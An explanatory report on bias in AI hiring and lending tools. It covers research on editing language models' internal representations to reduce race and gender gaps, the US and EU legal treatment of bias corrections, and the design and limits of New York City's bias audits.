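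A firm can then look elsewhere, for example at its inputs. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model before searching within one type. Choosing between types may be harder, since random forests were the most useful models in Laufer's experiment but also had the largest gaps.

### Editing a language model's internal calculations

An employer who uses a language model usually cannot retrain it 60 times. The simplest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found this unreliable. They gave models real résumés for information technology jobs, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which included the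 statement that fairness does not come from "shifting the bias".

The instructions seemed to work with simple prompts. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference in the commercial models.

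Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered only "yes" or "no", Meta's description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps vanished when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. An employer who had tested only the prompt that asked for reasoning, without the 10% limit, could easily have concluded that the model was unbiased.

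Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the models' internal calculations. At each layer of its network, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers edited these lists in four steps:

1. They ran the model on short scenarios that signalled different races and sexes, and calculated the average list for each group at each layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and rescaled the result. This gave a direction for race and another for gender, each a pattern of numbers that differs between the groups.
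3. They found the point halfway between the two groups along each direction.
4. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its internal numbers to that midpoint along both directions and left everything else unchanged.

For one direction, the edit is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

In this formula, v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction, v·u is the list's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 7 and 9, b is 8. A résumé at 8.7 moves down to 8, and one at 7.2 moves up to 8. Setting the position to zero would also remove the difference, but it would push both résumés far outside the range the model normally uses. When the researchers tried this, it badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

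The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college. Before the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the race direction using other texts, so the edit did more than remove the effect of particular names.

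The next table shows two side effects. MMLU tests general knowledge and reasoning, and the interview rates are for prompts with realistic details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
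| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that cannot fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. If a model favours one of two equally large groups by 12 points, raising the other group to the same level adds only 6 points to the average. This model's average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made it more lenient in general.

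With Mistral, the gap may have closed mainly because the interview rate for black candidates fell. If the interview rates come from the same tests as the 11-point gap, the edit lowered the rate from about 45% to 33% for black candidates and from about 34% to 33% for white candidates. An employer with a fixed number of interviews could lower its threshold and fill the remaining places from both groups, but one that followed the model's answers would interview fewer people without benefiting either group.

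The researchers also compared only black with white candidates and men with women, and did not test age, disability, pregnancy or combinations of race and sex. Disability is an important omission because Wang and colleagues found that post-trained models slightly penalise disabled candidates. An edit aimed at race and gender might increase that penalty, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The researchers tried the edit on only four open models, because it requires access to a model's internal numbers. An employer who rents a closed model would have to ask its developer to make the change.

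### Bias that survives a correction

Other researchers have confirmed that instructions are a weak remedy. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on sentences that mentioned two occupations and then "he" or "she", asking which worker the pronoun meant. In half of the sentences, the grammar allowed either answer. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose that occupation for one pronoun than for the other.

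When the researchers changed the task from completing a sentence to answering a question, a model's pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.94 between the two tasks. But the bias could still have shrunk, because the correlation would be perfect even if bias fell by 90% in every occupation. In Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% while the correlation was 0.94. The evidence that bias "persists" is therefore partly evidence that it shrank by a similar proportion across occupations.

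The researchers also tried several prompts meant to reduce bias. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with original bias |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Explain possible stereotypes before answering | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Reason with neutral placeholders first | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| State that all workers in an occupation defy its stereotype | 18.1% | −0.62 |
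| State that most of them do | 9.3% | −0.47 |

The last two prompts told the model, for example, that flutists are men and drummers are women. A negative correlation means the model now tended to lean the other way in the occupations where it had been most biased. The bias had partly reversed, but with the "most" version it had also shrunk to a third of its original size. The "all" version produced a negative correlation in three of the four models. The placeholder method, which worked well in this model, left a strong correlation in the other three. Sivakumar and colleagues found no prompt that worked consistently across models, tasks and characteristics.

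An older study gives reason for caution about internal edits. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings, an earlier technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways have similar lists. Other researchers had corrected gender bias in embeddings by removing the difference between "he" and "she" from words that should be neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", and by that measure the bias had almost disappeared.

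But "nurse" was still close to words such as "receptionist" and "caregiver", which people also associate with women. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity. After the correction, the clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before it and 50% for guessing. After a second debiasing method, they matched 85.6% of the time. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a program on 1,000 words to predict the gender association of 4,000 others, and it was right 89% of the time after the first method and 97% after the second.

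Most of this bias remained, though the usual test could no longer detect it, and none had moved to another group. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé-screening program could still learn from the remaining associations to prefer men.

Karvonen and Marks's edit removes a single direction for gender, like the one that failed here. They accept that an edited model may still associate nurses with women. But they measured decisions about candidates instead, and the gaps in those decisions shrank, even when the only clue to race was a college. Information about gender can remain in a model without affecting whom it selects for interview. It could still affect tasks they did not test, such as writing a reference or suggesting a salary.

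## Does the law treat correcting for bias as a remedy or as a new bias?

American law can treat a correction for bias as a remedy or as new discrimination, depending largely on how an employer or developer makes it. An employer can usually replace a poor test with a better one, but usually cannot change applicants' scores because of their race or sex, even to close a gap between groups. The federal government also argues that some corrections deceive customers by making AI less accurate. European Union law requires developers of certain systems to look for bias and lets them use sensitive data to do it.

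### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule harms one group more than others and the employer doesn't have a good enough reason for it.

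The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well. The requirements excluded far more black applicants than white ones. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three stages:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice selects one group at a much lower rate. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign.
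2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicants can still win if the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less impact.

A group gap is therefore not illegal in itself. But the third stage gives employers a reason to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps, like those in Laufer and colleagues' experiment.

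Correcting for bias can reduce liability for disparate impact but create liability for disparate treatment. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 40% of black applicants pass a hiring test. The second rate is two thirds of the first, so the employer risks a disparate impact claim. The employer could lower the pass mark for black applicants until 60% of them passed too, but then a white applicant and a black applicant with the same score could get different results because of their race.

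In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Rodolfa and colleagues' method of setting a separate threshold for each group worked well in public programmes, but an American employer that used it to score job applicants would probably break this rule.

Title VII protects white people and men as well. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination. An employer could face claims from white or male applicants if it uses one of the language models that favour black or female candidates. But disparate treatment normally requires proof that the employer acted because of race or sex, and it is unclear how that applies when the employer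 did not know that its model favoured one group.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

The best-known conflict between the two rules began in 2003, when New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the lieutenant exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed | 25 (58%) | 6 (32%) | 3 (20%) |
| Took the captain exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
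| Passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |

On both exams, the pass rate for black candidates was less than four fifths of the rate for white candidates. The city had 15 vacancies and could consider only the top scorers, none of whom were black. It feared a disparate impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city for disparate treatment.

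They won 5–4 in the Supreme Court in 2009. The majority held that the city had discarded the results because of the race of the people who did well. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The pass rates did not meet this standard, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or if it had refused a better alternative. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the city had good reason to doubt that the exams identified the best officers.

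Michael Briscoe, a black firefighter, then sued the city, claiming that its weighting of the lieutenant exam had a disparate impact. The written part counted for 60% of the total, so Briscoe ranked 24th overall despite having the highest score on the oral part. In 2011 an appeals court allowed his case to proceed.

New Haven could have chosen a different weighting before the exam with much less legal risk. The majority in *Ricci* said that employers designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. By analogy, a developer who corrects labels or collects better data before anyone applies is like an employer designing a test, while one who changes the results after seeing who succeeded is doing what New Haven did.

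*Ricci* does not settle whether an employer may consider the gap between groups when choosing among several trained models. Doing so resembles New Haven's reason for discarding the exams, but every applicant then faces the same rule, and nobody loses a result they have already earned.

### The federal government's position on disparate impact

In April 2024, several federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that existing civil rights laws applied to automated systems. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), they warned that the systems could discriminate because of unrepresentative data, historical bias or inputs that correlate with protected characteristics. They also said that innovation was compatible with these laws.

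The government has since reversed its position on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. The order's rationale is that employers who fear such liability will consider race to avoid it, which resembles the conflict in *Ricci*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

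A president cannot repeal part of Title VII, so job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, and states can enforce their own laws. But employers now face less risk from federal agencies if they leave a racial gap alone, and more if they use race to close it.

### The argument that corrections distort the truth

The Trump administration also objects to some corrections because it thinks they make AI less truthful. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order bars federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). The ideas the administration objects to include unconscious bias and systemic racism.

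One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, much as Gemini did with German soldiers. The example is persuasive because historical records show what the people looked like. The order covers only what the government buys, and a company can comply by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

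Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, applied the same argument to state laws. It claimed that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination could "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes. It also told the FTC to explain how federal law on deceptive business practices might override state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs.

### The FTC's theory of deception

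The FTC responded with a proposed statement on July 1, 2026. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. The law firm Steptoe sets out the FTC's reasoning in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The argument has six steps:

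1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems give the best output that technology allows.
2. Customers rely on these claims. The FTC cites a finding that people accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.
3. Customers therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
4. A company misleads them if it deliberately steers the system towards another goal without telling them. Its motive makes no difference, even if it is trying to obey a state law.
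5. The company can avoid deception by disclosing the other goal prominently enough to change what customers expect.
6. Federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes, including invented facts (hallucinations), do not count as deception under this theory, but a company could still be liable for misleading people about how often they occur.

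Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the statement's legal analysis covers only what companies claim about their models, not what the models output. To win a case, the FTC would have to show that a company had made an express or implied claim about its model and that the model did not match it.

Steps 5 and 6 are also hard to reconcile. If a company can avoid deception by disclosing that it corrects its model for bias, it can obey both the state and the FTC. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter suggest a possible reply, that a state law can also be an "obstacle" to the purpose of a federal law if it pressures companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully. They add that it is unclear whether a company could satisfy the FTC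 simply by announcing that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination laws.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on July 7 and still listed it as "proposed" at the end of August, a month after comments closed. In its press release, the FTC said the comments would help it write a final policy. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads the law, and courts could disagree.

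### Replies to the FTC

In its reply to the FTC, the American Civil Liberties Union distinguishes speech from conduct (ACLU 2026). It argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a company's decisions about what its chatbot will write, because those are editorial choices, but that the government may regulate a company's use of AI to choose tenants or employees, because that is conduct. A law against discrimination therefore doesn't force a company to say something false, just as a law against selling contraband doesn't.

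This distinction is clear for a program that only screens tenants, but less clear for a general-purpose language model, which one employee might use to write a poem and another to rank job applicants. The ranking is the employer's conduct, but a developer who retrains the model to make the ranking fairer could also change what it writes.

In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the research group EPIC argues that consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so complying with those laws cannot deceive them. It cites a poll in which 75% of people wanted companies to have to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate.

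The poll shows what people want more than what they expect, but the FTC has no better evidence. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), which those two digital rights groups wrote with a third, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), points out that the FTC cites no survey of consumers' expectations. It adds that companies advertise different goals. For example, xAI sells its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic promises that Claude is safe and secure as well as accurate.

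There may also be two sets of consumers: employers that buy a screening tool, who might expect it to find the best workers by any means, and the people being screened, who expect equal treatment. EPIC argues that a biased algorithm may itself be an unfair practice under Section 5, because applicants can lose a home or a job and usually cannot choose which software assesses them. The FTC has taken a similar view in the past, finding that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had harmed customers, especially women and black, Asian and Latino people, by using facial recognition without testing its accuracy.

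The EFF and its partners go further than the ACLU and treat the whole statement as a threat to free speech. They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to print a disclaimer if their reporting serves an ideology, and warn that a later government could use the same power against a model's answers about vaccines or climate science. They would prefer to require factual disclosures, such as a model's system prompt or the sources of its training data.

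Some critics accept part of the FTC's argument. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agree that consumers rely on AI companies' claims about accuracy and that the companies can be held to those claims, but they dispute the FTC's account of both the technology and the law. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, also thinks the underlying concern is genuine. He argues that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues goals very different from those they reasonably expect.

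### Is the uncorrected output the accurate one?

Both the December order and the FTC's statement suggest that a model is accurate until someone corrects it for bias. Whether that is true depends on what the model's label records.

| What the label records | What an uncorrected model can predict accurately | What a correction may do |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome the user cares about, such as whether a loan was repaid | That outcome | Make predictions less accurate, unless it fixes errors or adds information |
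| A substitute, such as cost instead of illness | The substitute | Make predictions of the real outcome more accurate |
| A past human decision | What the decision-maker would have done | Move the model closer to or further from a good decision |
| Nothing, as when a chatbot rates a résumé | Unclear | Depend on what the employer wants to know |

The FTC's argument is strongest in the first row. Suppose a bank buys a model to estimate each borrower's probability of default. The model gives 1,000 people in one group a 30% risk each, and 300 of them do default. If the developer secretly lowers their scores to 20% to match another group, the bank will plan for 200 defaults and face 300. The lowered scores mislead the bank about the risk, whatever the developer's reason for changing them.

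In the second row, the uncorrected model may be the misleading one. Obermeyer and colleagues' health-care model predicted costs well but underestimated how ill black patients were. If its maker had told hospitals that it measured medical need, the FTC's theory would count more against the original model than the corrected one. The ACLU gives a similar example from LinkedIn, where an algorithm recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

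The ACLU concludes that civil rights law helps make AI more accurate. This is true when the law leads a company to fix a poor label or collect missing data, but not always. If the labels are correct and base rates differ between groups, a company that equalizes selection rates may have to reject some people it correctly predicted would succeed.

The EFF and its partners argue that a language model has no unaltered version to return to. Pre-training teaches a model which words tend to follow others, not what is true, and developers must make choices in post-training to turn it into a useful product. The groups think accuracy is easy to define for a medical test with known answers, harder for job applications, and meaningless for a language model's behaviour as a whole.

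This is a good objection to treating the pre-trained model as the truth. But a model can still be wrong even if there is no agreed standard of accuracy for its behaviour as a whole. Gemini's images of soldiers were inaccurate, and a paired test can show that a model gives different scores to two résumés that differ only in the name. If a developer had deliberately trained a hiring model to prefer one group and hidden this from employers, the FTC would have a reasonable case. The evidence on current models does not show that developers intended the preferences researchers have found.

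Acting on an accurate prediction can be illegal. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a pension plan that required women to pay about 15% more than men because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the statistics, but the court held that Title VII forbids employers to treat a woman as merely an average member of her sex. In 2011, the EU's highest court ruled against insurance prices based on sex. The ban on disparate treatment therefore also requires some decision-makers to give up useful information, and the federal government does not describe that rule as a distortion of the truth.

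### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the first broad American law against AI discrimination in May 2024. *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. A developer that took certain steps was presumed to have used such care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption.

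The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, but it exempted systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It thus treated at least one kind of deliberate correction as a remedy. The law also imposed a duty of reasonable care, which did not require companies to equalize selection rates or change accurate predictions.

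xAI sued Colorado before the law took effect, partly on the ground that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The legislature had already postponed the law to June 30, 2026. In May, weeks before that date, it replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes as a lighter framework focused on disclosure. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* examines the dispute over the new version, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

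Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the federal campaign. The replacement dropped the special duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state's ordinary civil rights laws still apply to discrimination by AI. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC objects that AI companies can still be liable when customers use their products to discriminate.

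The FTC's remaining objection would apply to any law that makes companies liable for discrimination, including Title VII, because every such law gives them a reason to change a model that discriminates. The FTC would need to explain why this pressure leads to deception under Colorado's law but not under federal law.

### The Workday lawsuit

Workday sells software that many large employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

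In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had handed over part of their hiring decisions to its software. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over nationwide. Workday denies the allegations, and neither ruling decided whether its software discriminates.

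Disparate impact still matters to companies after the change in federal policy, because applicants can seldom prove that a software company meant to discriminate but may be able to show that its product rejects one group more often. If Mobley and the others succeed, Workday could have to defend its software as necessary for choosing good employees. The 1991 ban would make it risky to adjust scores by race or sex instead.

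### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers to check for bias in high-risk systems trained on data, including many used for hiring, credit and welfare. Under Article 10, they must examine their data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. They must pay particular attention when a system's outputs influence the data it will use later, as when police records reflect where a model sent officers.

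A developer often needs to know people's race or health to find such biases, but EU data protection law normally restricts the use of this information. Article 10 therefore permits developers to use it to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary. The main conditions are:

- Other data, including artificial or anonymous records, would not work.
- The developer limits access, protects the data and does not pass it to anyone else.
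- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or no longer needs to keep it.
- The developer records why it needed the data.

These conditions apply to data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex, age or nationality, which data protection law treats as ordinary personal data. Amsterdam could have checked Smart Check for bias against parents without this special permission.

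Even when developers are permitted to use sensitive data, EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate treatment, with limited exceptions for measures that help disadvantaged groups. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A European developer may therefore use data on ethnicity to find and replace a biased label, but adding points to every minority applicant's score would be much harder to justify.

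Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them and letting more companies use sensitive data to correct bias, including companies whose systems are not high-risk. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They kept the requirement that any use of sensitive data be strictly necessary.

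## How should a biased system be fixed if the bias can move?

An organisation should test a correction as carefully as it would test a new system, because closing one gap can open another. It can do this in seven steps:

1. Name the norm that the system breaks, and who chose it. "The model is biased" gives nobody a way to tell when the problem is solved, but "equally skilled men and women should have the same chance of an interview" does. Recording who chose the norm tells the people it affects whom to challenge. Lockwood cites the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to predict school grades during the Covid-19 pandemic. It marked down students from poorer schools, and its defenders called it fair and objective until widespread protests.
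2. Find the cause. Developers can replace a bad label, collect missing data, move a badly placed threshold, or stop using a model for a purpose it doesn't suit. The wrong remedy can do harm. Reweighting, for example, makes scores less accurate if the labels were correct.
3. Choose a measure and record what it leaves out. Selection rates do not show whether the system chose the right people, and error rates depend on labels that may be wrong.
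4. Measure every group on several measures, before and after the correction. Reporting each group's own rate makes levelling down visible. Combinations matter too, since a lender could pass separate tests for sex and disability and still exclude every disabled woman, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Manage AI Bias Instead of Trying to Eliminate It* points out.
5. Compare the system with the human process it would replace, as well as with a gap of zero. A model with a gap may still be fairer than the people who make the decision now.
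6. Run the system without consequences first. The model scores new cases while the existing process makes the decisions. If the original and corrected versions score the same cases, any difference between them comes from the correction.
7. Monitor live results, with a rule for stopping. A model can pass every test and then behave differently with new applicants, as in Amsterdam's stopped pilot. The organisation should set the rule before launch, when nobody yet has a bad result to explain away.

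### An audit that misses the new gap

Suppose a retailer uses a model to choose applicants for interview. The model favours men because it rewards warehouse experience. The retailer finds that this experience does not predict job performance, so it replaces that criterion with a timed online test on which men and women get similar scores.

The table uses invented numbers to show what share of each group the retailer's recruiters and the two versions of the model would select from the same 10,000 applicants. Each method selects 2,000 people to interview.

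| Group | Applicants | Recruiters | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,000 | 22.0% | 24.0% | 20.2% |
| Women | 5,000 | 18.0% | 16.0% | 19.8% |
| White | 6,000 | 21.7% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| Black | 4,000 | 17.5% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| Not disabled | 9,000 | 20.6% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| Disabled | 1,000 | 15.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |

The correction cuts the gap between men and women from 8 percentage points to 0.4. But the gap between disabled applicants and others grows from 1.1 points to 8.9, because some disabled people need more time for the test. Chance could easily produce the 1.1-point gap, but not the 8.9-point gap.

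The correction gives women 190 more interviews and disabled applicants 70 fewer, and a disabled applicant now faces a larger gap than women did before. The retailer might still call the correction a success because women gained more interviews than disabled applicants lost.

An audit limited to sex and race would miss this. Such audits often use an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so the four-fifths guideline corresponds to a ratio of 0.8. The correction raises the ratio for women from 0.67 to 0.98, and the ratio for black applicants is 0.95. The ratio for disabled applicants falls from 0.94 to 0.57, but the audit would not measure it.

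The corrected model has smaller gaps by sex and race than the recruiters do, but a larger one by disability. Before giving up on the model, the retailer should check whether the job requires speed. If it doesn't, the retailer can remove the time limit and measure the gaps again for every group. If it does, the retailer can still offer extra time to people whose disability affects the test more than it would affect the job.

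### What New York City requires

The audit in the example resembles those required by New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

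The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover disability or age, an omission critics pointed out when the city council passed the law (Fortune, 2021).

The law also sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results. Other discrimination laws still apply. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer can be liable for an AI tool's disparate impact unless evidence shows that the tool is necessary and that no less discriminatory practice would do. The retailer could therefore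 comply with Local Law 144 and still lose a disability case.

A low impact ratio does not prove bias. A comment in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit treats any difference between groups as bias, without checking whether the scores are valid.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio, which is the women's share divided by the men's, is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 200, and 140 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.43.

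### What reviews of the audits found

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

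Missing data make the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45 of a group's 100 known members and 50% of the most selected group, a ratio of 0.90. If 50 applicants of unknown background all belonged to the first group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the same applicants cannot belong to every group. When the researchers instead assumed that applicants of unknown background had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

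Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real records. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores, so the audit could not reveal anything about the tool.

Few employers have published audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports. Researchers suggested that a company might consider it less risky to ignore the law than to publish evidence that could support a lawsuit against it. But a missing audit does not prove a violation, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that many avoid the law by claiming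 that a human is involved in hiring.

The city has also enforced the law weakly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies. City officials had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the right department.

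The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. Its authors, Timko and Schmidt, work for a company that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to its clients, describes a more aggressive department with a new commissioner and a larger budget, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

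### How many people does an audit need?

Even a complete audit can miss a small gap if it includes too few people. The number needed in each of two equally large groups is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the groups' selection rates and d is the difference between them. The factor 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. For rates of 20% and 18%, n is 7.85 × 0.3076 / 0.0004, or about 6,000 people in each group. A gap of 5 points, between 20% and 15%, needs about 900 per group, and a gap of 10 points needs about 200.

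The total rises quickly when one group is small. The next table shows how many applicants an audit needs to detect the same 2-point gap.

| Smaller group's share of applicants | People needed in that group | Total applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 5% | 3,100 | 61,000 |
| 2% | 3,000 | 148,000 |

The retailer has 1,000 disabled applicants, so its audit will often miss gaps smaller than about 3.5 points. An employer with 50 disabled applicants could miss much larger gaps, so a finding of "no significant gap" may mean only that the audit was too small to detect one.

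New York's rules give an example in which a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. With so few people, the true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 64%.

The rules let auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish its size and selection rate. Leaving out a group of 17 people is reasonable. But in a pool of 150,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 2,990, which is enough people to detect a 2-point gap in selection rates. A minimum number of people would be a better cutoff than a percentage.

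Small employers can combine their records, as New York allows. But combined records can hide a problem at one company, because employers may use the same tool with different thresholds.

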